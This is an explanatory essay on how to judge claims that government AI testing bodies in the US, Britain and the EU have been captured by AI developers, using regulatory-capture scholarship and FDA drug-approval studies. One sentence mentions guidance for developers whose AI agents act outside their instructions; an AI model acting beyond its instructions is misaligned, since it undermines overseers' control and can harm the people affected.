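# Evidence standards for diagnosing regulatory capture of AI oversight bodies

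## What regulatory capture means and who tests AI models

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulator away from the public interest and toward its own. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), a collection of studies by economists, lawyers and political scientists, defines the term strictly enough to test an accusation. Regulation, as written or as applied, must repeatedly serve the industry at the public's expense, and the industry must have brought this about by its own intent and action. A rule can suit the firms without capture, because regulators make mistakes and some rules serve both the public and the companies.

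Critics now accuse testing bodies, the government units that evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior, of regulatory capture. Typically, a testing body clears a model that later helps someone break into a network, or it stops publishing its results, and a critic concludes that the AI companies have captured it. The critic may be right, but an order from a minister, a staff shortage, or a finding too dangerous to publish could also lead the body to stop publishing. To tell these causes apart, an observer has to know what the body would do if it served the public, whether it moved away from that, and whether the companies caused the move.

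### Where the idea came from

Concern about regulatory capture predates the term. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, relates the historian William Novak's argument that Americans were already worried about corporate influence over regulators well back in the nineteenth century. The best-known document from that period is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. The courts had already limited the Commission's functions. Olney wrote that what remained satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision that was "almost entirely nominal", and that the Commission would lean further toward the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence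 of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted it.

The political scientists Samuel Huntington, in a 1952 article on the same Commission, and Marver Bernstein, in a 1955 book on regulatory commissions generally, turned the prediction into a theory. They described agencies that start with public backing and drift toward the industry once the public stops paying attention.

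In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" from the start, whereas Huntington and Bernstein had described a decline. An industry has few members, each with a lot at stake, so they can organize and offer politicians money and votes, while consumers are numerous and each loses too little to bother. Established firms can therefore use state power to keep rivals out. Stigler's examples included state weight limits on trucks and the licensing of occupations.

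Wallach describes how capture theory helped persuade both US parties to deregulate from the 1970s on, when the government removed controls that had kept competitors out of air travel, trucking and long-distance telephony. Meanwhile, agencies responsible for one subject across many industries, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, had become prominent beside the older commissions that each regulated a single industry. People argued less about whether regulators protected established firms and more about whether they were strict enough. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the judge Richard Posner wondered whether dropping the term "capture" would be clearer. Carpenter and Moss widened it to cover lax regulation as well. The wider meaning is more useful for AI, since critics fear both rules that lock out small developers and tests too weak to catch anything.

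### The forms capture takes

*Entry-barrier capture*, the kind Stigler had in mind, produces rules that protect established firms from competitors. A testing body can contribute to this even if it can't license products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the US testing center, lists an agreement under which the center supports the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies buy. Suppose the largest developers persuaded such a body to recommend, for every government purchase, a set of tests that only a company with its own secure laboratory could run. Smaller developers would lose the government as a customer, even though nobody had banned their products.

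*Corrosive capture* makes rules, testing or enforcement weaker than the law or the public interest calls for. It would occur, for example, if developers pressed a testing body to stop testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and the body stopped for no scientific reason. Carpenter and Moss are slower to call it capture when elected politicians openly loosen the rules, because voters have then had some say. Voters have no such say when an agency quietly stops doing what its statute requires.

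*Cultural capture* describes a way of influencing regulators, whereas the other two categories describe results, either of which it can produce. Regulators come to share the industry's view of the problem and sincerely act on it. The legal scholar James Kwak, whose chapter Wallach summarizes, traces this to regulators identifying with the people they regulate, deferring to high-status executives, and wanting to avoid conflict with those they meet face to face. In a testing body, evaluators who used to work at AI companies and who speak with company staff every week might come to ask only whether a new model is more dangerous than the models already on sale. They would defend this standard in good faith, without anyone having bribed or threatened them.

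That sincerity makes cultural capture very hard to prove. Kwak accepts that it may fall short of the strict definition but thinks scholars should study it anyway. Carpenter and Moss apply the strict definition to it, counting a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about. Their standard seems right for anyone who means to act on a charge of capture. Without the requirement of harm, every evaluator whom a company persuaded with a good argument would count as captured.

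Capture also comes in degrees. *Weak capture* lowers the net benefit of regulation but leaves it positive. A testing body might soften its public summaries to please developers but still find flaws that the developers fix before release. *Strong capture* leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or with a replacement. This could happen if a body's approval were worthless but widely trusted, so that hospitals and government agencies stopped doing their own checks. The degree of capture depends on harm to the public, not on the regulator's motives. Carpenter and Moss note that a regulator wholly devoted to the industry's interests could still be only weakly captured if its work did some good. They expect weak capture to be fairly common, and they warn against treating every case as a reason for abolition. Where the capture is corrosive, abolishing the body may give the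 industry more of what it wanted.

### The US center

The US testing body has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By October 12 the center appeared under its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

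The center cannot stop a release or compel a company to hand over a model. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. The center was not created by statute. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

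Access therefore depends on what each developer agrees to. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed agreements that allow the center to test their models before and after release, as CDO Magazine reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Such agreements may achieve little in practice. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Taylor, who helped establish the center and now runs an AI company, mainly regrets that the original team lacked both the money and the access to work inside and alongside the leading developers, a gap that had not closed by August 2026. However, the center needs nobody's permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2026 it evaluated two from Chinese companies, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

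The center's publication record is disputed. ABC News (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried an Associated Press report that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why its reports on the safety of particular systems had ceased. The center has continued to issue guidance. In October, it and the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for developers whose AI agents act outside their instructions. In late November the center released a draft on measuring "uplift", roughly the extra ability that an AI system gives its user, and asked for comments in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The gap is therefore in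 findings about named models, and it is wrong to say that the center publishes nothing.

The center's official purposes make it harder to show that it has been captured. NIST calls the center industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, and also assigns it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. When the center's chief of staff presented its focus areas in March 2026, the first was spreading the adoption of AI through the US economy (NIST, 2026). Some of what looks like favor toward the industry is therefore part of the center's assigned job. It is fair to ask whether that job serves the public, but the question concerns the officials who assigned it.

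### The British and European bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is not a regulator, as the government made explicit in the institute's founding paper. Like the US center, it has no statutory power to demand a model or to block one, and developers give it early access voluntarily. It publishes research, some results of its model evaluations, and Inspect, a free software framework that others can use to run their own tests. It also works jointly with the US center, which has a much smaller budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's according to ABC News. Better funding lets a testing body build more of its own expertise, but it does not oblige developers to provide access.

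The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models with legal backing from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those do not settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

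Even so, the AI Office does not license models. A developer can put a general-purpose model on the European market without waiting for the Office to test it, and the strongest powers apply only once the Commission decides to use them. Much of what the Office has published is guidance, including a July 2025 code of practice that developers can sign to show how they meet their duties. The companies took part in the consultations on that code. Such participation gives an industry a chance to influence its regulator, but it also teaches the regulator what is technically possible, so it is not enough on its own to establish whether capture has occurred.

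### Capture without a veto

A company can have reason to capture a body that it is free to ignore. As Olney explained in his letter, supervision that is mostly nominal can still satisfy the public's demand for it, and so head off stricter supervision. A favorable report from a government tester is useful to the company when customers are nervous or a legislature is drafting a bill.

Influence over such a body would show up in its ordinary work, beginning with the choice of what to test. NIST directs CAISI's national security evaluations toward "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". There may be good reasons for that focus, but a danger outside it can go unexamined even if nobody has judged it to be small. The findings also depend on how much time and access the testers have. A team that has three days with a model trained to refuse dangerous requests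 will probably find less than a team that has a month with a version that doesn't refuse. Even if both teams report their results truthfully, someone summarizing them can change "we found no such ability in three days" to "the model lacks this ability".

A testing body can also withhold its findings, but if it has no veto, it then gives up most of its influence. ABC News draws a comparison with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. Car buyers can use those results even if the regulator never orders a recall.

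All three bodies also depend on the companies for information. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's law on frontier AI, Singer and colleagues (2026) observe that the developers hold much of the relevant technical expertise, which is why the law leaves risk management to them and has government check their claims. Taylor would narrow the gap by placing government evaluators with the teams that build the models. This would improve access, but it would also create the daily contact through which, on Kwak's account, regulators come to think like the industry. As a safeguard, Taylor would make the methods public and the measurements reproducible so that outsiders can check the evaluators' work. This works well for results that can be published, but is weak for classified tests, such as the cyber benchmark that a June 2026 executive order uses to define which models it covers.

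A body's powers also determine where evidence of capture is likely to appear. When the European Commission formally requests access to a model, the AI Act requires it to state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, which creates a written record. If an American or British evaluator drops a test because a developer objected, the only record may be an email.

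## The three things a capture claim must show

Carpenter and Moss turn their definition of capture into a three-part test. A claim must (1) offer a "defeasible" model of the public interest, (2) show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry, and (3) show that the industry deliberately pursued the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They call a claim that meets all three requirements the "gold standard" for a diagnosis. Capture must also be repeated, so a testing body that drops one test at a developer's request does not yet count as captured.

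A "defeasible" model of the common good is one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong, which rules out formulas such as "the body should act responsibly". Nobody can prove such a model, because it is a judgment, so the accuser has to state it openly and defend it. For a testing body, a usable model might be that it should test every leading AI system for help with making pathogens before release and publish a summary of the result. A biologist could object that even a summary would guide attackers, and the accuser would then have to answer the objection or change the model.

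Carpenter and Moss leave open where the baseline comes from, mentioning both the repeated decisions of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics. In an essay for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggests using the intent of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for the EU's AI Office, which enforces a detailed law. The US center has no statute yet, so an observer must rely on executive orders and NIST's description of the center's job. Officials can rewrite both far more easily than a law.

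Showing a shift requires a comparison. A body that once did better can be compared with its own earlier practice, but one that was weak from the start has to be compared with what the baseline calls for. The claim must also show that the shift favored developers. For example, a body that stops publishing scores that developers had been quoting in their advertising has changed its policy, but perhaps not in their favor.

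Even the industry's gain can be hard to establish. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades its regulator to cut the cost of a new standard from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion. The firms are better off than if they had not lobbied, but worse off than with no standard. Whether the public lost depends on the original standard. If its costs far exceeded its benefits, the lobbying may have moved policy closer to the public interest, in which case there was no capture.

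The requirement about the industry's conduct can be met even if the firms' action was neither the only cause of the shift nor the main one. Carpenter and Moss word the intent requirement in two ways, one stricter than the other. When they explain the definition, they require firms to "actively and knowingly push regulation away from the public interest", but in the test itself, the firms need only have acted in pursuit of the shift.

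If a developer's executives honestly believe that pathogen tests are a waste of time and press a testing body to end them, they may not be guilty of capture under the stricter wording. The looser wording is easier to apply, because letters and meeting notes can show what a company asked for but seldom what its executives believed about the public good.

### Winners, motives and predictions

In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), his chapter in the book he edited with Moss, Carpenter observes that several generations of scholars have found agency decisions that match the industry's wishes, but few have shown that capture was the reason.

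Stigler supplied the theory behind this shortcut, writing in a 1975 note that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". On this view, we learn what a law is for by finding out who gains from it. He allowed that his theory would be contradicted if a group with more to gain and lower costs of political action lost to a group with less to gain and higher costs. But this test still only compares winners with losers. The economist Roger Noll pointed out in 1989 that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners, and for organizations that represent them, is almost certain to find some.

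Carpenter and Moss, who agree with Noll, give the example of the economist Kip Viscusi, who noted in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes to federal limits on workplace cotton dust once they complied with them. He presumed that the firms now liked the limits because the cost of meeting them kept newcomers out. But a rule can also survive because of inertia, because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public supports it.

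Regulation can even benefit companies that opposed it. The established drug companies stood to benefit most from the US drug laws of 1938 and 1962, because regulation made it more expensive for newcomers to enter the market. Yet they fought both laws "tooth and nail", as Carpenter recalls in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a collection of essays on Stigler's theory. Someone who inferred intent from results would wrongly conclude that the companies had pushed for these laws.

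Motive is not an adequate substitute either. Most regulated companies would gain from a more lenient regulator, so motive does not distinguish the companies that acted from those that did not. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbors heard a son quarrel bitterly with his father days before the father's murder. The quarrel would justify questioning the son but not convicting him. Similarly, a testing official who leaves for a job at a developer raises suspicion, but to show capture, an investigator would need evidence that the prospect of the job changed a decision.

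Olney's 1892 letter about the railroad commission comes closer, because advice to make use of a regulator bears on intent. But to confirm his forecast, a historian would need the commission's later decisions, an argument that they harmed the public, and evidence that the railroads caused them. A leaked email in which an AI executive predicts that a testing body will "come around" would need the same kinds of support.

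### How a neutral regulator can favor large firms

Large firms can have an advantage even when the regulator has no wish to favor them. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) shows this with a mathematical model of drug approval, based on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the model, all firms have the same political influence and product quality, so any advantage must come from something other than capture.

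The regulator in the model gains by approving a drug, because patients press for treatments, but loses reputation if the drug harms people. A recall would not restore that reputation, so approval is effectively final. As trial results arrive, the regulator revises its estimate of the drug's danger and becomes more certain of it. Delay hurts the regulator politically but provides more information, which is most useful when the regulator is most uncertain. The best policy is therefore to approve a drug once its estimated danger falls below a threshold that starts strict and loosens as uncertainty shrinks.

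Familiar firms benefit from this policy. A drug's danger depends partly on the drug and partly on how careful its maker is. If the regulator has reviewed many of a firm's earlier drugs, it starts the next review with less uncertainty about the firm, has less to learn by waiting, and tends to approve sooner. Large firms submit more drugs, so they get quicker approvals. Up to a point, even a familiar firm with a below-average safety record gets quicker approvals than a newcomer, because the regulator has a better idea of how careful it is.

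The first firm to treat a disease has another advantage. In the model, patients who already have a drug that works for them stop pressing for new ones. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60 percent of them. An equally effective second drug can cure only 240 of the remaining 400. The regulator therefore has less reason to hurry, and the second firm waits longer. Large firms tend to enter new markets first, so they get this benefit as well.

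Carpenter concluded that Stigler was wrong to treat an advantage as proof of capture, but not that drug regulation is free of capture. When he gave some firms in his model political influence, early entrants' advantage grew, so political influence and other causes can contribute to it at once.

The model also offers a way to tell them apart. If familiarity explains the quicker approvals, the advantage of large firms should shrink or vanish when an investigator compares firms with the same number of past submissions. If pressure from patients explains the head start, it should depend on how well the patients are organized, not on how well the manufacturers are. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), a follow-up by Zucker, Carpenter and others, tested the early-entrant model on US drug reviews. In ProMarket's collection, Carpenter reports that the model fits the FDA's behavior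 far better than Stigler's theory does.

An AI testing body could easily produce the same pattern. Evaluators who have tested nine models from one developer know its software and staff, so they might finish the tenth in days but need weeks for a start-up's first model. Someone who saw only the waiting times would suspect favoritism. The fairer comparison is between developers whose models the evaluators have tested equally often.

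Regulators who rely on companies for information can also look captured when they are not. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* describes a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which regulators of a complex industry need specialized knowledge that the firms hold. Regulators pursuing the public interest can then make decisions that seem to favor the industry, and the result may be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation.

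### The closest case

Carpenter and Moss looked for an American case that would satisfy the whole test, and the closest they found was the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled entry into the airline business. Critics had widely argued that its rules did not serve the public. At a Senate hearing in February 1975, Donald Baker, a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, blamed the Board's broad discretion and how the Board used it. He added that regulatory agencies had generally used such discretion in favor of the people they were supposed to regulate.

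Even here, Carpenter and Moss write that proof "remains elusive" on whether the airlines deliberately sought the shift and did so powerfully enough to cause at least part of it. Baker's testimony shows that a well-placed official believed the charge, but not what a particular airline asked for and how the Board responded. The gap is easy to overlook in hindsight, because the government later abolished the Board and many people now take its capture for granted.

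Wallach reads this footnote passage as an admission that probably no case satisfies the definition without controversy. This objection is serious because a test that nothing passes does little to distinguish captured agencies from sound ones. But the Board falls short because evidence is missing, and that kind of evidence can exist, such as a company's request, an official's reply, and a draft that changed between the two. The case does suggest that full proof will be rare, and AI testing bodies, which date from 2023 at the earliest, have had little time to leave a record.

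### Whether to require intent

Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring intent may cause them to miss real capture. They accept the risk because they believe false diagnoses are currently far more common than missed ones.

Their book supports this belief with studies of radio, offshore drilling and mine safety, in which well-known accusations of capture look weaker on inspection. But well-known accusations are a poor sample, because they leave out capture that nobody noticed. Another weakness is that the argument covers how often each error occurs but not how much harm it does. A false charge can discredit a useful testing body, and a missed case can leave a dangerous model untested.

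The hardest cases for the requirement come from finance. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, opens with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. During the lawsuit, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. Kwak places the episode in a long series of federal decisions that favored the financial sector, several of which contributed to the crisis that began in 2007.

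Even so, Kwak doubts that the pattern meets the definition. A bad outcome does not prove that the policy was bad, and people could plausibly argue at the time that freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee limits would make credit cheaper. The regulator's intent is also unclear, since it may simply have read the statute that way. Kwak finds the public interest easier to establish where officials ignored a specific rule. For instance, the Office of Thrift Supervision let the bank IndyMac backdate a capital injection so that it looked sounder than it was.

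Kwak argues that firms can nonetheless exploit regulators' loyalties and their respect for status to achieve "the practical equivalent of capture". Some of this would pass the strict test, because the test requires intent only from the industry, and a regulator's sincerity doesn't rule out capture. If developers set out to place sympathetic experts on a testing body's staff, and testing then weakened in a way that harmed the public, a capture claim could succeed even if every one of those experts acted in good faith.

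The strict test excludes influence that nobody planned. Evaluators and developers who trained at the same universities and share the same friends may come to think alike without any company seeking it. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that such influence is very hard to prove, because regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them and data on regulators' social ties are scarce. In an earlier post, Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology.

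The legal scholar Engstrom is skeptical of claims of capture through ideas because, as *Corralling Capture* argues, such capture begins to resemble the ordinary marketplace of ideas, in which some win and others lose. Karthik Ramanna is also skeptical, concluding in ProMarket's collection that researchers cannot identify this sort of capture empirically when it weakens regulation.

Wallach finds that Carpenter and Moss's own book applies the standard unevenly. In one chapter, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee infers capture at the Department of Transportation from businesses' heavy participation in rulemaking and their consistent influence on the results. She never states what rules would have served the public, so her data cannot show whether businesses captured the agency or persuaded it with better arguments.

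Engstrom also finds little solid evidence for the classic kind of capture, in which firms win through money and organization. He adds that scholars may have looked in the wrong place. They have concentrated on rulemaking, where agencies must give notice and invite comments, but capture is a greater worry in small decisions such as whether to bring an enforcement case.

An AI testing body works mostly through small decisions, such as which tests to run, how many days to spend on them, and how to word the summary. These decisions are harder for outsiders to see than formal rules made in public, so a lack of proof of capture is weaker evidence that a testing body hasn't been captured than it would be for a rulemaking agency.

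In ProMarket's collection, Carpenter still wants "rigid empirical criteria" and remarks that most of the criticism comes from what he calls the regulatory left. But he has come to doubt the word "capture" because critics so often use it when they merely dislike an outcome.

The dispute is partly about the word "capture". Testing that has become too weak needs fixing even if no company planned to weaken it, and nobody has to prove intent before investigating. Intent matters more for assigning blame and choosing a remedy, since limits on lobbying will not help if the cause is a shared outlook. It makes sense to require proof of intent for an accusation of capture and to describe unplanned influence in other terms.

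### What an incomplete claim can still say

Carpenter and Moss recognize that citizens and policymakers nearly always have to judge from inconclusive data. They don't ask people who lack part of the proof to keep quiet, only to be careful about what they have established, which honestly means making a smaller claim. A critic who has a baseline and a shift but no evidence of industry action can say that testing has fallen short of what the public needs, for reasons still unknown. A critic who has a developer's emails and a change that followed from them, but no defended baseline, can say that the industry influenced the body, possibly for the better. If the developer lobbied and the body did not change its position, the critic can report an attempt at influence. If only a convincing causal link is missing, the critic can still fairly report that the companies asked for a harmful change and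 then got it.

The table sorts statements people might make about an AI testing body. "None" means the statement may justify a closer look but establishes no part of the charge.

| Statement | Part of the test it supports | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Its founding order tells it to test for help with biological weapons." | Public-interest baseline | Evidence that it stopped or weakened those tests |
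| "It used to publish findings on named models and has stopped." | Shift, if the baseline calls for publication | Whether the change served the companies, and who caused it |
| "A developer asked it to drop a test, and it did so a week later." | Shift, and industry action and intent | Why the public needed the test, whether this happened repeatedly, and other possible causes |
| "Developers threatened to withhold their models unless it shortened its tests." | Industry action and intent | Whether the body gave way, and whether the public lost by it |
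| "The largest developers gain most from the tests it recommends." | None | Evidence that they sought those tests, and that other tests would serve the public better |
| "It finishes large developers' tests faster." | None | A comparison with developers it has tested equally often |
| "Its evaluators used to work at AI companies." | None; this shows a possible motive or channel of influence | A decision that those ties changed |
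| "A model it tested later helped an attacker." | None | Whether the body departed from its baseline, and why |

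## Measuring whether testing has become weaker than the public interest requires

An investigator who suspects that a testing body has become too lenient should choose a baseline before collecting any figures. Otherwise it is too easy to pick whichever standard the body has missed. Four practical sources of a baseline for AI testing are the body's statute or founding mandate, its own published test plan, the practice of independent evaluators (non-government organizations that test AI models made by others), and an estimate of costs and benefits.

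### Choosing the baseline

The best argument for using the mandate as a baseline is that legislators or ministers wrote it, not the accuser, so a body that falls short of it has failed by a standard with some public authority. Carpenter and Moss accept this kind of baseline, since their definition of corrosive capture refers to what the legislation intended. A vague mandate is much less useful, because a body told only to "evaluate serious risks" could comply by running one test or a hundred.

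A mandate can also openly favor the industry. The Minerals Management Service oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan, whose study Wallach summarizes, found a broad public consensus behind the agency's priority on producing energy, although the agency looked like an obvious case of capture because some of its officials had taken bribes and lavish gifts. It was following its mandate when it rushed to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico to development, so that decision was not a shift away from the mandate. A critic could still argue that the mandate was bad for the public, but would then need a different baseline.

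The strictest reading of a statute can also be wrong, and people can reject it for reasons that have nothing to do with the industry. In the 1990s the FDA, the US drug regulator, tried to regulate tobacco under its existing drug law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in another chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, treats this as plainly correct and blames the opposition on capture. Wallach replies that the law would apparently have forced cigarettes off the legal market, since nobody could ever show them to be safe, and that every former chief counsel of the FDA opposed the move.

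A published test plan is usually far more specific than a mandate, and may name the tests, the time allowed for each and the score that would cause alarm. The body chose these terms, so it can hardly call them unreasonable later. But a body already under the industry's influence can publish an easy plan and follow it perfectly. A plan therefore helps detect departures from past practice but is little help in judging whether that practice was adequate.

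Independent evaluators' practice helps answer that second question because it shows what skilled testers can do with current models. It also keeps up with the technology, unlike a mandate from several years ago. However, these organizations choose their own subjects, may depend on the same developers for access, and don't have to answer for delaying a useful product. If most of them run a test that the government body omits, the body should explain the omission to the public, but it may have a good reason for it.

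Only a cost-benefit estimate addresses the public's interest directly. Moss and Carpenter give a simple version. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the value lost to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that would justify the regulation. Capture is weak if B − K − C is at least η, and strong if it is less than η. Suppose a testing program prevents $50 million of harm a year and costs $10 million, and any positive net benefit would justify it. If industry influence destroys $15 million of the program's value, the net benefit is still $25 million, so the capture is weak. If it destroys $45 million, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off without the program.

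B is hard to estimate. Even in drug regulation, with decades of medical records, estimates are imprecise. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, estimated the deaths from one kind of rushed drug review at between 1,400 and 9,000 a year, a more than sixfold range. The range for AI testing would be wider still, because much of the benefit would come from preventing attacks that have never happened. A rough estimate is enough to reject an absurd baseline, such as one that would delay every model by a year to catch a trivial flaw, but not to decide whether a body should test for ten days or fifteen.

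A sensible order is to start with the mandate where it is specific, fill the gaps from the published plan, and use independent practice to check that the plan isn't too easy. If the verdict depends on which baseline the investigator picks, the investigator should tell readers.

If a body has no statute, as with the US center, the investigator should use the orders and agreements that serve in its place and say that they have less authority than a law. If those are also vague, the investigator has to base the baseline on independent practice and a rough estimate of costs, and the accuser has to defend it as a judgment about what the public needs.

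When a body's mandate has been rewritten, an investigator should compare its testing with both the current version and the earlier one. If a minister removes biological weapons from the body's list of subjects in March and the body stops testing for them in April, it has followed its current mandate, but its testing has become weaker by the standard of the earlier one. The investigator can then ask whether the change served the public, and anyone who alleges capture would have to look for the industry's influence on the minister. Someone has to keep dated copies of each version of the mandate, because agencies often replace the text on their websites without leaving the old version up.

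### Signs of a shift

Once the baseline is settled, the investigator can look for departures from it. Each sign in the table could have an innocent explanation, which an accuser should check before treating the sign as evidence.

| Sign | What to measure | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Less access | Working days with each model before release, and whether testers had a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests | Better tools let the testers finish sooner |
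| Dropped tests | Share of the planned tests that the body ran on each model, with its reason for every omission | All recent models get the same score, so the test no longer tells anyone much |
| Moved thresholds | The dates on which the body set a threshold, learned the result and changed the threshold | The result exposed a mistake in the test |
| Softened findings | Changes in severity between the draft and the released report | Reviewers corrected an overstatement or cut details that would help an attacker |
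| Late publication | Days from the end of testing to publication, and whether the report came out before the model did | The developer needed time to fix a flaw |
| Unequal treatment | Access, tests and delays for each firm, compared across similar models | Some models are riskier, or the testers know some firms' systems better |
| Disagreement with independent evaluators | Share of serious concerns about the same version of a model that the body confirms | The independent evaluators raised false alarms |

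Total testing days can hide a decline in the time spent on each model. If a body tests four models for 20 days each one year and ten models for eight days each the next, it does 80 days of testing in both years. It could truthfully report that it tested more than twice as many models with no cut in effort, though each model received less than half the testing time. The investigator should therefore record the days spent on each model and the number of testers, since two people may do less in ten days than six people do in five.

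The order of events matters most when judging a change to a threshold. Suppose a body has announced that it will raise an alarm if a model helps untrained volunteers complete at least 50 percent of a laboratory procedure. The volunteers reach 54 percent, and a week later the body raises the threshold to 60. The timing is suspicious, but the change could be justified if a comparison group without the model reached 49 percent, because the old threshold would then have been measuring how easy the procedure was. An investigator can check whether the body also applied the new threshold to models it had tested earlier, and whether it has ever lowered a threshold after a model scored just below it. If the body corrects its mistakes only when the correction helps a developer, it needs to explain why.

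Softening is harder to measure because it involves judgment about words. A draft's finding that a model gave working instructions in six of 20 attempts might become "sometimes provided partial assistance" in the released version. An investigator can give both passages to two readers who don't know which came first, and ask each to grade how serious the danger sounds. If the readers agree with each other and consistently grade the released versions lower, the editing tends to make the danger sound less serious. The editing may still be justified, since the drafts may have overstated the danger. The investigator would need the underlying test results to decide which version was more accurate.

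Average publication delay is misleading if it covers only published reports. Suppose a body used to publish ten reports a year, each after 60 days, and now publishes three after 40 days and withholds seven. Its average delay has improved. The share of evaluations that the body publishes within, say, 90 days is a better measure because it also counts the withheld reports.

Comparisons between firms need the same care, and should allow for the advantage that familiar firms have in Carpenter's model of drug approval. Comparisons with independent evaluators should use the same version of a model with the same safeguards. Otherwise the two teams may disagree only because the developer fixed a problem between their tests.

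### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The best example of measuring this kind of shift comes from the FDA. *Corrosive Capture?* (2014), Carpenter's chapter in the book he edited with Moss, starts from the idea that the agency looks like a natural target for capture, because it decides whether a drug can be sold and oversees a very rich industry. Wallach reports that Carpenter finds the entry-barrier kind of capture doesn't fit the FDA, but is more sympathetic to the corrosive kind. On this account, the agency's reliance on fees from drug companies let the industry's political organizations "shape the conversation about how drugs ought to be regulated", which led to hurried and lax reviews.

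The 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act introduced fees that companies paid the FDA to review their drugs. The FDA hired more reviewers and, in return, accepted deadlines. It had six months to review "priority" drugs, which offered an important advance, and 12 months for the rest. Congress cut the 12 months to 10 in 1997. The FDA had to meet these deadlines for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), critics objected at the time that the arrangement created a conflict of interest, but no study had effectively tracked its impact on drug safety.

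Carpenter, the physician Jerry Avorn and the medical student Evan James Zucker tried to do that in a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They examined how approval times changed once there were deadlines, using all new drug molecules that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They then compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. A drug counted as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14 percent had such a problem, compared with 3 percent of the others.

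The FDA immediately disputed the result. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency said it could not reproduce the numbers, and Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its drug center, said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If he was right, approval near the deadline was normal and therefore weak evidence that a decision was rushed.

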